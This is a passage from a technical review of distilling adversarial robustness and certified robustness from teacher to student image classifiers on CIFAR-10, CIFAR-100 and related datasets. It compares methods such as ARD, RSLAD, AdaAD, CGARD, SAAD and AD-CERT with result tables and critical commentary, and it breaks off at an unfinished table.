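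Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher produced a student no more robust than one trained on labels alone. KDIGA recovered much of the teacher's robustness at a perturbation size of 0.003 but little at 0.01, and it lowered the student's clean accuracy by 12 points. One would expect the weaker robustness at the larger size, because the method controls slopes only at the image itself.

The student's size does not explain most of the shortfall. A ResNet-50 student has the same design as its teacher and could in principle copy it exactly, yet it kept 12.4% at 0.01, compared with the teacher's 49.0%. Doubling the depth to ResNet-101 added only 0.3 points.

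Some students were more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 taught by an ordinarily trained vision transformer, ViT-S/16, had 25.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.003, compared with the teacher's 6.0%. The most dramatic case in the paper is less trustworthy, because the paper lists another transformer, DeiT-S/16, at 48.9% under PGD but 0.4% under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, and gives two different clean accuracies for it.

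Copying alone cannot make a student more robust than its teacher. One possible explanation is that a well-trained teacher has small loss gradients on its training images, so matching them mostly shrinks the student's. One could test this by replacing the teacher's gradient with zero, which would penalize the student's gradient directly. Shao and colleagues compared KDIGA with ordinary training, ordinary distillation and one adversarial method, but not with this penalty.

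KDIGA also worked for fine-tuning an existing network. After learning from the robust ResNet-50, a pretrained ViT-S/16 kept its clean accuracy, at 77.7%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.0% to 32.6% at 0.003, but was only 1.1% at 0.01. (The paper's text gives the starting figure at 0.003 as 0.4%, but its table lists that figure for ResNet-18.)

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 student was a MobileNetV2, and its teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. In the table below, ARD is distillation on adversarial examples, and the combined method also matches gradients on those examples. The last two columns give terms from Proposition 2, measured on 1,000 test images.

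| Network | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Linearity gap at 8/255 | Gradient mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92 | 82.36 | 72.28 | 56.68 | – | – |
| Labels only | 91.82 | 7.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.7 | 4.10 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.56 | 42.74 | 12.55 | 5.97 | 10.3 | 1.96 |
| KDIGA | 93.03 | 60.68 | 30.16 | 17.81 | 4.9 | 0.59 |
| ARD | 91.65 | 80.35 | 49.49 | 20.73 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
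| KDIGA with ARD | 90.67 | 81.82 | 52.58 | 27.50 | 2.4 | 0.38 |

Here ordinary distillation did pass on some robustness, but most of it was gone once perturbations reached 4/255. KDIGA tripled accuracy at 8/255 and had the highest clean accuracy in the table, but its accuracy under attack was still 39 points below the teacher's.

KDIGA is about as robust as ARD only at perturbation sizes near 8/255, though Shao and colleagues describe the two as comparable. At 1/255, ARD was almost 20 points better. Shao and colleagues set ARD's label weight to 0.5 to keep the comparison even, and note that ARD is more robust when that weight is zero.

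Judging by the last two columns, KDIGA's linearity gap may be what held it back. The gap was larger than ARD's, although KDIGA matched the teacher's gradients about as well. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a gradient mismatch of 0.59 adds at most about 1.0 to the bound, if the gradients use the same pixel scale. The linearity gap adds 4.9. Better gradient matching at clean images would therefore do little to tighten this student's bound. Both numbers are far above 0.69, so Proposition 2 helps to explain the results but gives no guarantee for these students.

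### Comparing outputs instead of gradients

Lee and colleagues found that direct gradient matching barely helped a student that already trained on attacked images. They used CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet teacher with 38.83% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The student reached 24.77% with ARD alone. They then added a gradient-matching term at 13 weights from 1 to 10,000, and the best result was 25.33%. At the highest weight, clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 43.2% and robust accuracy fell to 19.2%.

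Heavier weights on the gradient-matching term reduced the average distance between the student's and teacher's gradients from 0.142 to about 0.104. But the cosine between them, which measures agreement in direction, was 0.439 without the term and never rose above 0.455 with it. The student may have reduced the loss mainly by shortening its gradients rather than turning them towards the teacher's. Lee and colleagues argue instead that matching input gradients directly is a hard optimisation problem because the gradients contain fine pixel-level detail.

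Their alternative, IGDM, needs no second derivatives. It takes the perturbation δ that the attack has already found and penalises the difference between

student(x + δ) − student(x − δ) and teacher(x + δ) − teacher(x − δ).

If a network is linear over this distance, the difference between its two outputs is twice its Jacobian times δ. KDIGA matches one combination of the outputs in every input direction. IGDM matches all the outputs, but only in the direction where the attack does the most damage. IGDM also compares the networks at a finite distance from the image, so it can correct a student whose slope is correct at x but changes nearby.

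Adding IGDM to ARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.77% to 28.79%. It also brought the student's input gradients closer to the teacher's, reducing the distance between them to 0.101 and raising their cosine similarity to 0.571. IGDM improved several other adversarial methods too, and the best combination reached 30.32%. Unlike KDIGA, these methods need attacked images during training.

### Slopes in other kinds of distillation

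Gradient matching does not always make training difficult. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites a proof that, in an idealised setting, matching derivatives makes gradient descent converge faster. In chemistry, a student has to learn slopes as part of its task. *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields* (2025) distils large models that predict the forces on atoms into small, fast ones. The student learns to match the teacher's energy Hessian, which contains the derivative of every force with respect to every atomic position, with the sign reversed. For N atoms this matrix has 3N rows and columns, so the method uses only a sample of it at a time.

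Work on control policies offers some evidence that copying a teacher's input gradients can work better than penalising large ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies policies that choose an action from the current state and a goal. Policies trained on distant goals responded too strongly to the state and too weakly to the goal. Penalising the size of the state Jacobian gave modest gains on simple tasks but failed on harder ones with several objects. Copying the state Jacobian of a teacher trained on nearby goals improved performance across a suite of 16 environments, with especially large gains in manipulation tasks. The aim was neither compression nor resistance to attacks, so the two methods still need to be compared on robust image classifiers.

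*Teaching the Teacher*, first posted in July 2025, compares its spectral-norm penalty, which smooths the teacher globally, with a Jacobian penalty, which smooths it locally at the training points. Over 20 datasets, the Jacobian penalty raised the students' average R², the share of variance that a student's formula explains, by 0.053, while the spectral-norm penalty raised it by 0.036. The Jacobian penalty may work better because it allows the teacher's output to change sharply where there are no data.

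The Jacobian penalty did better on 19 of the 20 datasets, but the median lead was only about 0.005, and three datasets account for most of the average lead. The smoothness measurements also look unreliable. For the unpenalised network on the California Housing dataset, the paper reports an average gradient length of 34.9 and a product bound of 12.5. A true upper bound on gradient length cannot be lower than the average, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or use a different scale.

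## Matching a robust teacher on attacked inputs

Gradient matching controls a student's slopes at each training image and leaves the rest of the neighbourhood alone. Adversarial distillation searches the neighbourhood for a point where the student does badly and trains the student to match a robust teacher there. Write T for the teacher's probabilities and S for the student's. In its basic form, the method adjusts the student's weights to lower the average over the training images of

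KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)),

where δ is a perturbation within the allowed radius, found by attacking the current student. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

### One training step, and what later methods changed

Goldblum and colleagues introduced the first version, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), in 2020. With the settings now common on CIFAR-10, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the teacher on a batch of clean images and keep its probabilities.
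2. Attack the student's cross-entropy with the true label, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 each within a radius of 8/255.
3. Run the student on the attacked images and compute the KL divergence from the teacher's clean probabilities.
4. Update the student's weights to lower it.

Suppose the teacher gives a clean image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class is correct, and the attack has pushed the student to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.21. Its derivative with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives −0.3, 0.3 and 0. Adversarial training on the label would give −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Matching the teacher therefore produces a smaller correction, and it stops raising the first class's probability once the student reaches 0.7. If the teacher gave the first class 0.999, matching it would be almost the same as training on the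 label.

Later methods changed the attack, the target or both:

| Method | What the attack increases | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|
| ARD (2020) | The student's cross-entropy with the label | The teacher's output on the clean image |
| RSLAD (2021) | The student's divergence from the teacher's clean output | The teacher's output on the clean image |
| AdaAD (2023) | The divergence between the two networks on the attacked image | The teacher's output on the attacked image |

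RSLAD replaces hard labels with the teacher's soft labels throughout, including in the attack. IAD (2021) keeps ARD's attack but relies less on the teacher for images where the teacher's prediction under attack looks unreliable. AdaAD backpropagates through the teacher at every attack step, which takes a lot of computation. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports that ARD completed 17.8 epochs an hour, while AdaAD completed 1.2 and used nearly six times as much memory.

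### How robust small students are now

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents CGARD, one of the latest methods. CGARD searches for two points near each image at once. The first is an attack on the student. The second is a point where the teacher's cross-entropy is no higher than on the clean image, so the teacher is at least as sure of the right answer. The search maximises the difference between the student's output at the first point and the teacher's output at the second. The student then learns to match, at the first point, a mixture of the teacher's outputs at both points, with weight 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

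The table gives percentages, and AutoAttack is run at 8/255. The teacher is a WideResNet 34-10 trained by squeeze training, a form of adversarial training that uses low-loss perturbations as well as high-loss ones. The first four rows below the teacher's row are for methods that use no teacher. PeerAiD trains the student with guidance from a specialised peer network.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
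|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.75 | 54.33 | 84.75 | 54.33 | 29.19 | 29.19 |
| Clean images only | 95.28 | 0.00 | 91.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.50 | 48.04 | 79.99 | 45.11 | 24.68 | 23.25 |
| TRADES | 82.78 | 47.63 | 80.98 | 46.51 | 22.69 | 23.18 |
| Squeeze training | 83.43 | 50.01 | 80.05 | 47.12 | 26.04 | 24.64 |
| ARD | 83.29 | 50.01 | 81.80 | 48.67 | 26.42 | 26.02 |
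| IAD | 82.84 | 50.10 | 81.44 | 48.06 | 26.80 | 26.36 |
| RSLAD | 82.98 | 51.49 | 83.11 | 50.28 | 28.00 | 26.94 |
| AdaAD | 84.28 | 52.02 | 83.86 | 49.95 | 27.80 | 25.55 |
| PeerAiD | 82.63 | 50.25 | 82.12 | 48.76 | 27.97 | 26.92 |
| CGARD | 82.96 | 52.46 | 82.19 | 50.86 | 28.49 | 27.66 |

On CIFAR-10, the CGARD students keep 97% and 94% of their teacher's robust accuracy, far better than any method that copies slopes or norms has done at this radius. But much of that accuracy doesn't come from the teacher. A ResNet-18 trained with squeeze training alone reaches 50.01%, the same as ARD reaches with a teacher. CGARD improves on squeeze training by 2.45 points for ResNet-18 and 3.74 points for MobileNetV2.

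CGARD's lead over the best earlier method is only 0.44 to 0.72 points. Li and colleagues give no spread between runs, and they state the training schedule (300 epochs) only for CGARD's students. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the standard deviation over three runs was often between 0.1 and 0.6 points, so the ranking at the top of the table could easily change. Searching for both points at once seems to help. The ResNet-18 reached 52.46% with this joint search, compared with 51.01% when the search found the favourable point first and the attack afterwards.

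Smaller students keep less of a teacher's robustness. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) paired a robust teacher of 46 million parameters with different students in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. Their baseline method trains each student to match the teacher's outputs and hidden features on attacked images.

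| Student's parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% |
| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% |
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% |

From the largest student to the smallest, clean accuracy falls by 6% of its value and robust accuracy by 17%. The direction is consistent with the law of robustness, although that law concerns the Lipschitz constant and these results measure test accuracy. The size comparison doesn't include students trained without a teacher, so we can't tell whether a teacher helps more or less as the student shrinks. At 11 million parameters, the same method beats TRADES, which uses no teacher, by 2.0 points. Takahashi and colleagues also added a second teacher trained only on clean images, which raised clean accuracy by up to about one point and barely changed robustness at that size.

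All of these students train on the teacher's own data. When those data are private, a generator network has to produce the training images instead. In this setting, the best ResNet-18 student in *Out of Thin Air* reached only 32.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for its teacher. The student's clean accuracy was 66.44%.

### When a more robust teacher gives a worse student

The teachers above have modest robustness by current standards. RobustBench lists a WideResNet 94-16 with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, yet it teaches worse than a network with 54%. Lee and Chung distilled 15 RobustBench teachers into a ResNet-18, using six methods for each. The table shows six of these teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. The last column is the share of training images on which attacks transfer, as explained below.

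| Teacher | Design | Parameters (millions) | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Students' average | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WideResNet 34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet 70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| Carmon | WideResNet 28-10 | 36 | 59.53% | 48.50% | 65% |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet 94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
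| Gowal | WideResNet 28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |

TRADES without any teacher gave the same ResNet-18 46.46%, so three of these six teachers did harm on average.

Zi and colleagues, who proposed RSLAD, had already found that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's up to a point and then falls. They called this robustness saturation and attributed it to the capacity gap between the two networks. The results in the table are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Sehwag's teacher teaches badly although it is the same size as the student, while Rebuffi's teaches well although it is 24 times as large. Carmon's and Gowal's teachers have the same design, but their students differ by more than six points.

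The poor teachers have something else in common. Their students suffer from robust overfitting: accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks on the test images and then declines. With RSLAD, the students of Gowal's and Bartoldson's teachers lost 7.0 and 5.4 points between their best epoch and the last, while those of Chen's and Rebuffi's lost 0.2 or less. (This probably also explains why PGD training without a teacher scores just 40.85% in Lee and Chung's comparison and 48.04% in the CGARD paper. The first figure looks like a last-epoch result.)

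The poor teachers are also very confident on images that the student's attack has altered. To test whether confidence causes the overfitting, Lee and Chung took Rebuffi's good teacher and mixed increasing proportions of the true label into its outputs. Overfitting grew with the proportion, and students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more under attack. This is better evidence than a correlation across teachers because nothing else about the teacher changed.

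Their explanation is that the student's attacks fail to transfer to the teacher. Let δ_S be an attack on the student and δ_T an attack on the teacher. An image counts as transferable if the teacher's output at x + δ_S is closer, in KL divergence, to its output at x + δ_T than to its clean output. Suppose a teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.55 under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers that probability to 0.70, the attack transfers. If the attack lowers it only to 0.94, it doesn't transfer, and the student gets a near-certain target on an input chosen to disrupt its own prediction as much as possible.

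Images on which attacks transfer are far more useful in training. Using Bartoldson's teacher, Lee and Chung trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued on a subset. Continuing with only the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% for the other 45,161 and 44.42% for all 50,000.

Their method, SAAD, therefore keeps every image but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image. Entropy is zero for a certain answer and at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten classes, so images with confident targets get little weight. Lee and Chung prove that high entropy implies transfer, but their bound is too weak to use. It is the entropy plus the logarithm of the smallest probability the teacher assigns under its own attack. If that probability is 0.001, the bound is at most 2.3 − 6.9 = −4.6, but it must be at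 least 0 to guarantee transfer. They acknowledge this and treat the weighting as a heuristic.

| Student and teacher | Teacher | TRADES, no teacher | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Bartoldson | 73.71 | 46.46 | 41.66 | 44.42 | 44.55 | 44.94 | 50.34 |
| ResNet-18, Gowal | 63.38 | 46.46 | 40.79 | 40.57 | 43.27 | 44.76 | 50.35 |
| MobileNetV2, Bartoldson | 73.71 | 46.50 | 41.24 | 42.56 | 43.01 | 43.57 | 49.88 |
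| MobileNetV2, Gowal | 63.38 | 46.50 | 41.47 | 41.78 | 41.95 | 44.83 | 48.29 |

SAAD is the only method in the table that beats TRADES, but its weighting explains only part of the gain. SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the later epochs, a known remedy for robust overfitting. When Lee and Chung added the same averaging to the other methods with Gowal's teacher, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained with AdaAD and IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. That leaves about 2.2 points of SAAD's original 5.6-point lead over this student to attribute to the weighting.

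Changing the teacher is also easier. With Chen's WideResNet 34-10 as the teacher, AdaAD with IGDM gives the ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 53.45% without any weighting, three points more than SAAD achieves with a teacher that is 17 points more robust.

### Training images that small networks cannot learn robustly

Low transfer describes the failure but doesn't explain why confident targets do damage when the confident teacher is usually right. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the damage to particular training images.

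They trained 60 models on CIFAR-10 for each of four network designs, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They stopped training each model at its peak robust test accuracy, before overfitting set in, and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. An image is robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 models get its attacked version wrong, and learnable if all 60 get it right.

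| Design | Unlearnable | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet 28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet 34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

So every MobileNetV2 fails on the same 18% of the training set, but the larger networks fail on only about 3%. The last row may be wrong, because the paper prints the same two numbers for WideResNet 34-10 on CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error in one of the tables, but the row above it supports the same conclusion. A more serious problem is that these are training images. A large network may get some of them right at its peak because it has memorised them, and the drop from 8,979 would then overstate how much more it has really learned.

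The set also depends on the attack. For ResNet-18 it shrinks from 5,217 images at 8/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255.

Given enough epochs, the network can still fit the "unlearnable" images as noise. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. It still reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on those images, and its robust test accuracy declined along the same curve as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images did much more harm. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore contribute almost nothing to robustness on new images.

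### The confident and the uncertain teacher in a two-layer model

Lee and Chung then prove, in a simplified setting, that confident supervision on such images is enough to ruin a student. The setting has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each image consists of several patches, one of which carries the signal while the others are random noise. The signal is α·y·u in a learnable image and α·y·v in an unlearnable one, where u and v are perpendicular directions and α is the signal strength.

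The student has two layers and a cubic activation, so its output is the sum of (w·p)³ over all its weight vectors w and all patches p. The weight vectors must stay perpendicular to v, so the student cannot respond to the signal in an unlearnable image. Both teachers classify learnable images with a wide margin and ignore the noise. On unlearnable images, the confident teacher uses v and predicts one class with high probability, while the uncertain teacher doesn't use v and gives each class a probability of one half.

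The gradient shows why this matters. Let z be the student's output times y, so that z is positive when the student is right, let σ(z) be its probability for the true class, and let q be the teacher's. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to z is

σ(z) − q.

Training then goes through these stages:

1. The student picks up u early. Its output on learnable images approaches the teacher's, and their gradients fade.
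2. On unlearnable images z is still close to 0, so σ(z) is about one half.
3. With the uncertain teacher, q is also one half and the gradient is about zero. Nothing more happens.
4. With the confident teacher, q is close to 1 and the gradient is about −0.5. The student can raise z only through the noise patches, so its weights turn towards the noise of those particular images.
5. An attacker can now add the memorised noise pattern to a new image, where it outweighs the signal u.

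The student's error under attack tends to zero with the uncertain teacher but is at least about one half with the confident one, even though the student has learned u equally well in both cases. Adversarial training without a teacher behaves like the confident case, because a label is a target with q = 1, but it succeeds if the training set contains no unlearnable images.

The model is idealised in ways that favour this result. It assumes that the small network cannot detect a certain feature at all and that each image consists of one signal patch and pure noise, which is not true of real networks and images. The training attack can change only the signal patch, and all the test images are learnable. The theorem also requires the patch dimension to be at least roughly the square of the number of training images, the teacher's margin to grow with that dimension, and the number of unlearnable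 images to be at most on the order of the dimension's logarithm. CIFAR-10 is far from this regime, since thousands of its images are unlearnable for ResNet-18. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers only a limited training time, though this is longer than it takes for training with the confident teacher to go wrong.

The pattern still appears outside those conditions. In a simulation with 200 training examples and patches of dimension 100, only the confident teacher's student collapsed as the share of unlearnable examples grew. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. A ResNet-18 taught by Gowal's teacher got steadily worse on attacked test images, as did one without a teacher. The student of Chen's teacher stayed stable, and its robust accuracy on the training set levelled off below 100%, as expected if the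 student did not fit the unlearnable images.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

This suggests a way to pick a teacher before distilling. One can train a reference network of the student's design with PGD, collect the training images it gets wrong under attack at its peak, and compute each candidate teacher's average entropy on the attacked versions of those images. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, higher entropy went with higher final robustness in the student, with a correlation above 0.9. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not help predict it.

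The next table gives a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy with four teachers, when training and testing use the same radius.

| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1.906 | 80.18% | 72.03% | 55.47% |
| Rebuffi | 1.582 | 81.42% | 71.13% | 53.48% |
| Bartoldson | 0.872 | 79.89% | 66.70% | 44.39% |
| Gowal | 0.198 | 79.46% | 65.47% | 41.85% |

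The students are within two points of each other at 2/255, where almost no image is unlearnable, and nearly 14 points apart at 8/255, which fits the theory well. The teacher also mattered more than the distillation method. Across five methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 had between 38.4% and 43.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.882 had between 48.7% and 52.7%.

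Lee and Chung compare their score with clean and robust accuracy, but not with the teacher's entropy over the whole training set. A teacher that is uncertain on hard images is probably less certain everywhere, so the correlation alone can't show that uncertainty on the unlearnable images is what matters. A direct test would be to raise the temperature of a confident teacher. Dividing its logits by 3 raises its entropy on every image without changing its robustness. If its students improved, the problem with Bartoldson's teacher would be how confident its outputs are, not what it has learned. One could then soften the outputs only on the unlearnable images and see how much of the improvement remains.

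It would be interesting to run the same test on CGARD, which searches for points where the teacher is at least as confident as on the clean image. Li and colleagues tried one teacher per dataset, so it is unclear whether their method would still work with a confident teacher.

### Are these students smoother?

Robust accuracy depends on a network's slopes relative to its margins, so a student with wider margins than its teacher can be just as robust with a larger Lipschitz constant. High robust accuracy therefore does not show that the student has inherited the teacher's smoothness.

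The RSLAD and AdaAD losses encourage different kinds of smoothness. RSLAD compares every attacked point with the same target, the teacher's clean output. If its attack always found the largest divergence and training reduced that to zero, the student's probabilities would be constant throughout the region, however steep the teacher is. If the largest divergence were 0.02, the student's probabilities would differ from the target by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, summed over all classes, by Pinsker's inequality. This bound limits how much the probabilities can change across the region, but not how abruptly. AdaAD compares the two networks at the same attacked point, so a perfect match over the region would also copy the teacher's slopes. Only AdaAD therefore passes on the teacher's smoothness in LONDON's sense.

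None of the papers on adversarial distillation discussed here reports a student's local Lipschitz constant, so what happens in practice is unknown. In their argument for CGARD, Li and colleagues assume that the teacher's logits have a local Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ∞ norm, but they never estimate it. They show that a cross-entropy of c guarantees a margin of at least −ln(eᶜ − 1), and divide this bound by 2L to get a safe radius for the teacher only. With c = 0.1 and L = 10, the margin is at least 2.25 and the radius is 0.11.

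The closest measurement of smoothness is Shao and colleagues' linearity gap, which was much smaller for an ARD student than for one trained on labels alone. One would expect a smoother network to have a smaller gap, but a nearly linear loss can still be steep.

Robust overfitting would be a good case for measuring slopes and margins. Between its best and last epochs, a ResNet-18 under PGD training lost its robustness on 10.2% of the test images, though it still classified over 95% of those images correctly when they were clean. Either its slopes near those images had grown or its margins had shrunk. Computing the Jacobian and the margin at each test image would show which, and on CIFAR-10 that takes only ten backward passes per image. Making the same measurements on the teacher, and on a student-sized network trained without a teacher, would show whether distillation transfers any smoothness.

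## Proving robustness for a distilled student

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on the share of images that are safe. A lower limit comes from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe.

A classifier's accuracy under attack can be far higher than the share of images a verifier can prove safe. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. With up to ten minutes per image, the verifier proved only 1.2% of the first 500 test images safe, so most images have neither a successful attack nor a proof of safety.

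### When a teacher's guarantee covers its student

Suppose a verifier has proved a teacher safe at an image x of class y. Write t and s for the logits of teacher and student, and suppose that no student logit differs from the teacher's by more than η anywhere in the perturbation ball. For any point x′ in the ball and any rival class j,

s_y(x′) − s_j(x′) ≥ (t_y(x′) − η) − (t_j(x′) + η) = t_y(x′) − t_j(x′) − 2η.

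If the teacher's margin stays above 2η throughout the ball, the student also predicts y throughout it. With a teacher margin of at least 1 and η = 0.4, the student's margin is at least 0.2. At η = 0.5 the guarantee fails, since the student's logit for y could be 0.5 too low where another class's is 0.5 too high.

Agreement on the training data does not prove that the student is robust. Suppose the input is a single number x, the teacher's margin is 1 everywhere, and the student's margin is 1 − 10|x|. The margins are equal at a training point x = 0, but the student misclassifies every input more than 0.1 away. KDIGA's Proposition 1 avoids this problem only by assuming that both networks are linear. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove a condition with the same factor of 2, but it compares the student's logits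 at one attacked input with the teacher's at the clean image, so it covers only that attacked input.

They also measured how much robustness can be lost when a student is trained to match its teacher on clean images. A CIFAR-10 student with the same design as its robust teacher reached 89.9% clean accuracy, slightly above the teacher's 88.7%. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the student's accuracy fell to 30.7%, compared with 72.4% for the teacher. In a second pair, at 8/255, the student's accuracy was 0.5% and the teacher's was 42.5%. Lack of capacity can't explain these gaps, because the networks were the same size.

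In practice, the student itself has to be certified, because proving a value of η directly is usually a bigger job than verifying the student alone. The proof would have to bound the difference between student and teacher, which is a network that contains both.

### Training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to bound a network's outputs. It gives every pixel an interval with centre μ and radius ε, then pushes the intervals through the layers:

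1. At a linear layer, the centres become Wμ + b and the radii become |W|r, where r holds the old radii and |W| the absolute values of the weights.
2. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval.
3. At the output, subtract each rival's highest possible logit from the true class's lowest. If every result is positive, the image is safe.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives bounds that are always valid but often loose, because it ignores how features vary together. Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and two hidden units both equal x. If the output is their difference, it is always 0, but IBP gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

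Certified training puts the worst-case logit differences from step 3 into the cross-entropy, which trains the network to keep the intervals narrow. This lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, pure IBP training gives 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy. Better methods combine the interval loss with the loss on an attacked image. The interval loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while the attack loss is a lower bound because the attack may miss the worst point. MTL-IBP, for example, takes a weighted average of the two.

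The proof has to come from a verifier after training, because that average is not a bound. Melis and colleagues try IBP first, then tighter linear bounds, and finally branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by whether an undecided ReLU is on or off. They allow up to 1,000 seconds per image.

### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, adds a robust teacher to this recipe. With T and S for the two networks' probabilities and δ for a PGD attack on the student, the loss is

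(1 − α)·KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) + α·(interval loss with the true label).

The weight α is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The first term is the distillation part of ARD. Melis and colleagues prove that it equals adversarial training with soft labels, up to a constant:

KL(T ‖ S) = −Σ Tᵢ·log Sᵢ + Σ Tᵢ·log Tᵢ.

The second sum does not involve the student, so it does not affect the gradient. The first is the usual cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. This holds for any distillation loss of this form, and here it means that AD-CERT is MTL-IBP with soft labels in the attacked half.

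As in ARD, soft labels give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.7 and 0.2 to two classes, the soft-label loss is lowest when their logits differ by ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25. The interval term still uses hard labels, for which a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the finite target matters less at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.01.

The next table gives percentages for AD-CERT. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and MNIST radii are on a scale from 0 to 1.

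| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

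The student's two limits are now at most 3.3 points apart. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, though they tested only ten images per teacher. If that is right, the students learned from the teacher's predictions but got their guarantee from the interval term, not from the teacher. The guarantee comes with lower clean accuracy, which at 8/255 is almost 20 points below the teacher's.

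### Matching features instead of outputs

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-DIST, which trains the student to match the teacher's features at the input to the last layer. It uses IBP to compute an interval for each student feature, shrinks the interval towards the feature's value on the attacked image, and penalises the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the clean image to the farther end of the shrunken interval. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's is 0.8 under attack, and the IBP interval is 0.2 to 1.6. Shrinking it halfway gives 0.5 to 1.2, so the penalty is (1.0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. CC-DIST adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss, which mixes attacked and interval logits before computing the cross-entropy.

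Its experiments include the cleanest test of whether a teacher helps, because they repeat the same training with and without one, six times each. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a point, but certified accuracy barely changed. The teacher has to be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.5%, lower than with no teacher.

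Here are the best published figures, clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP, no teacher | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
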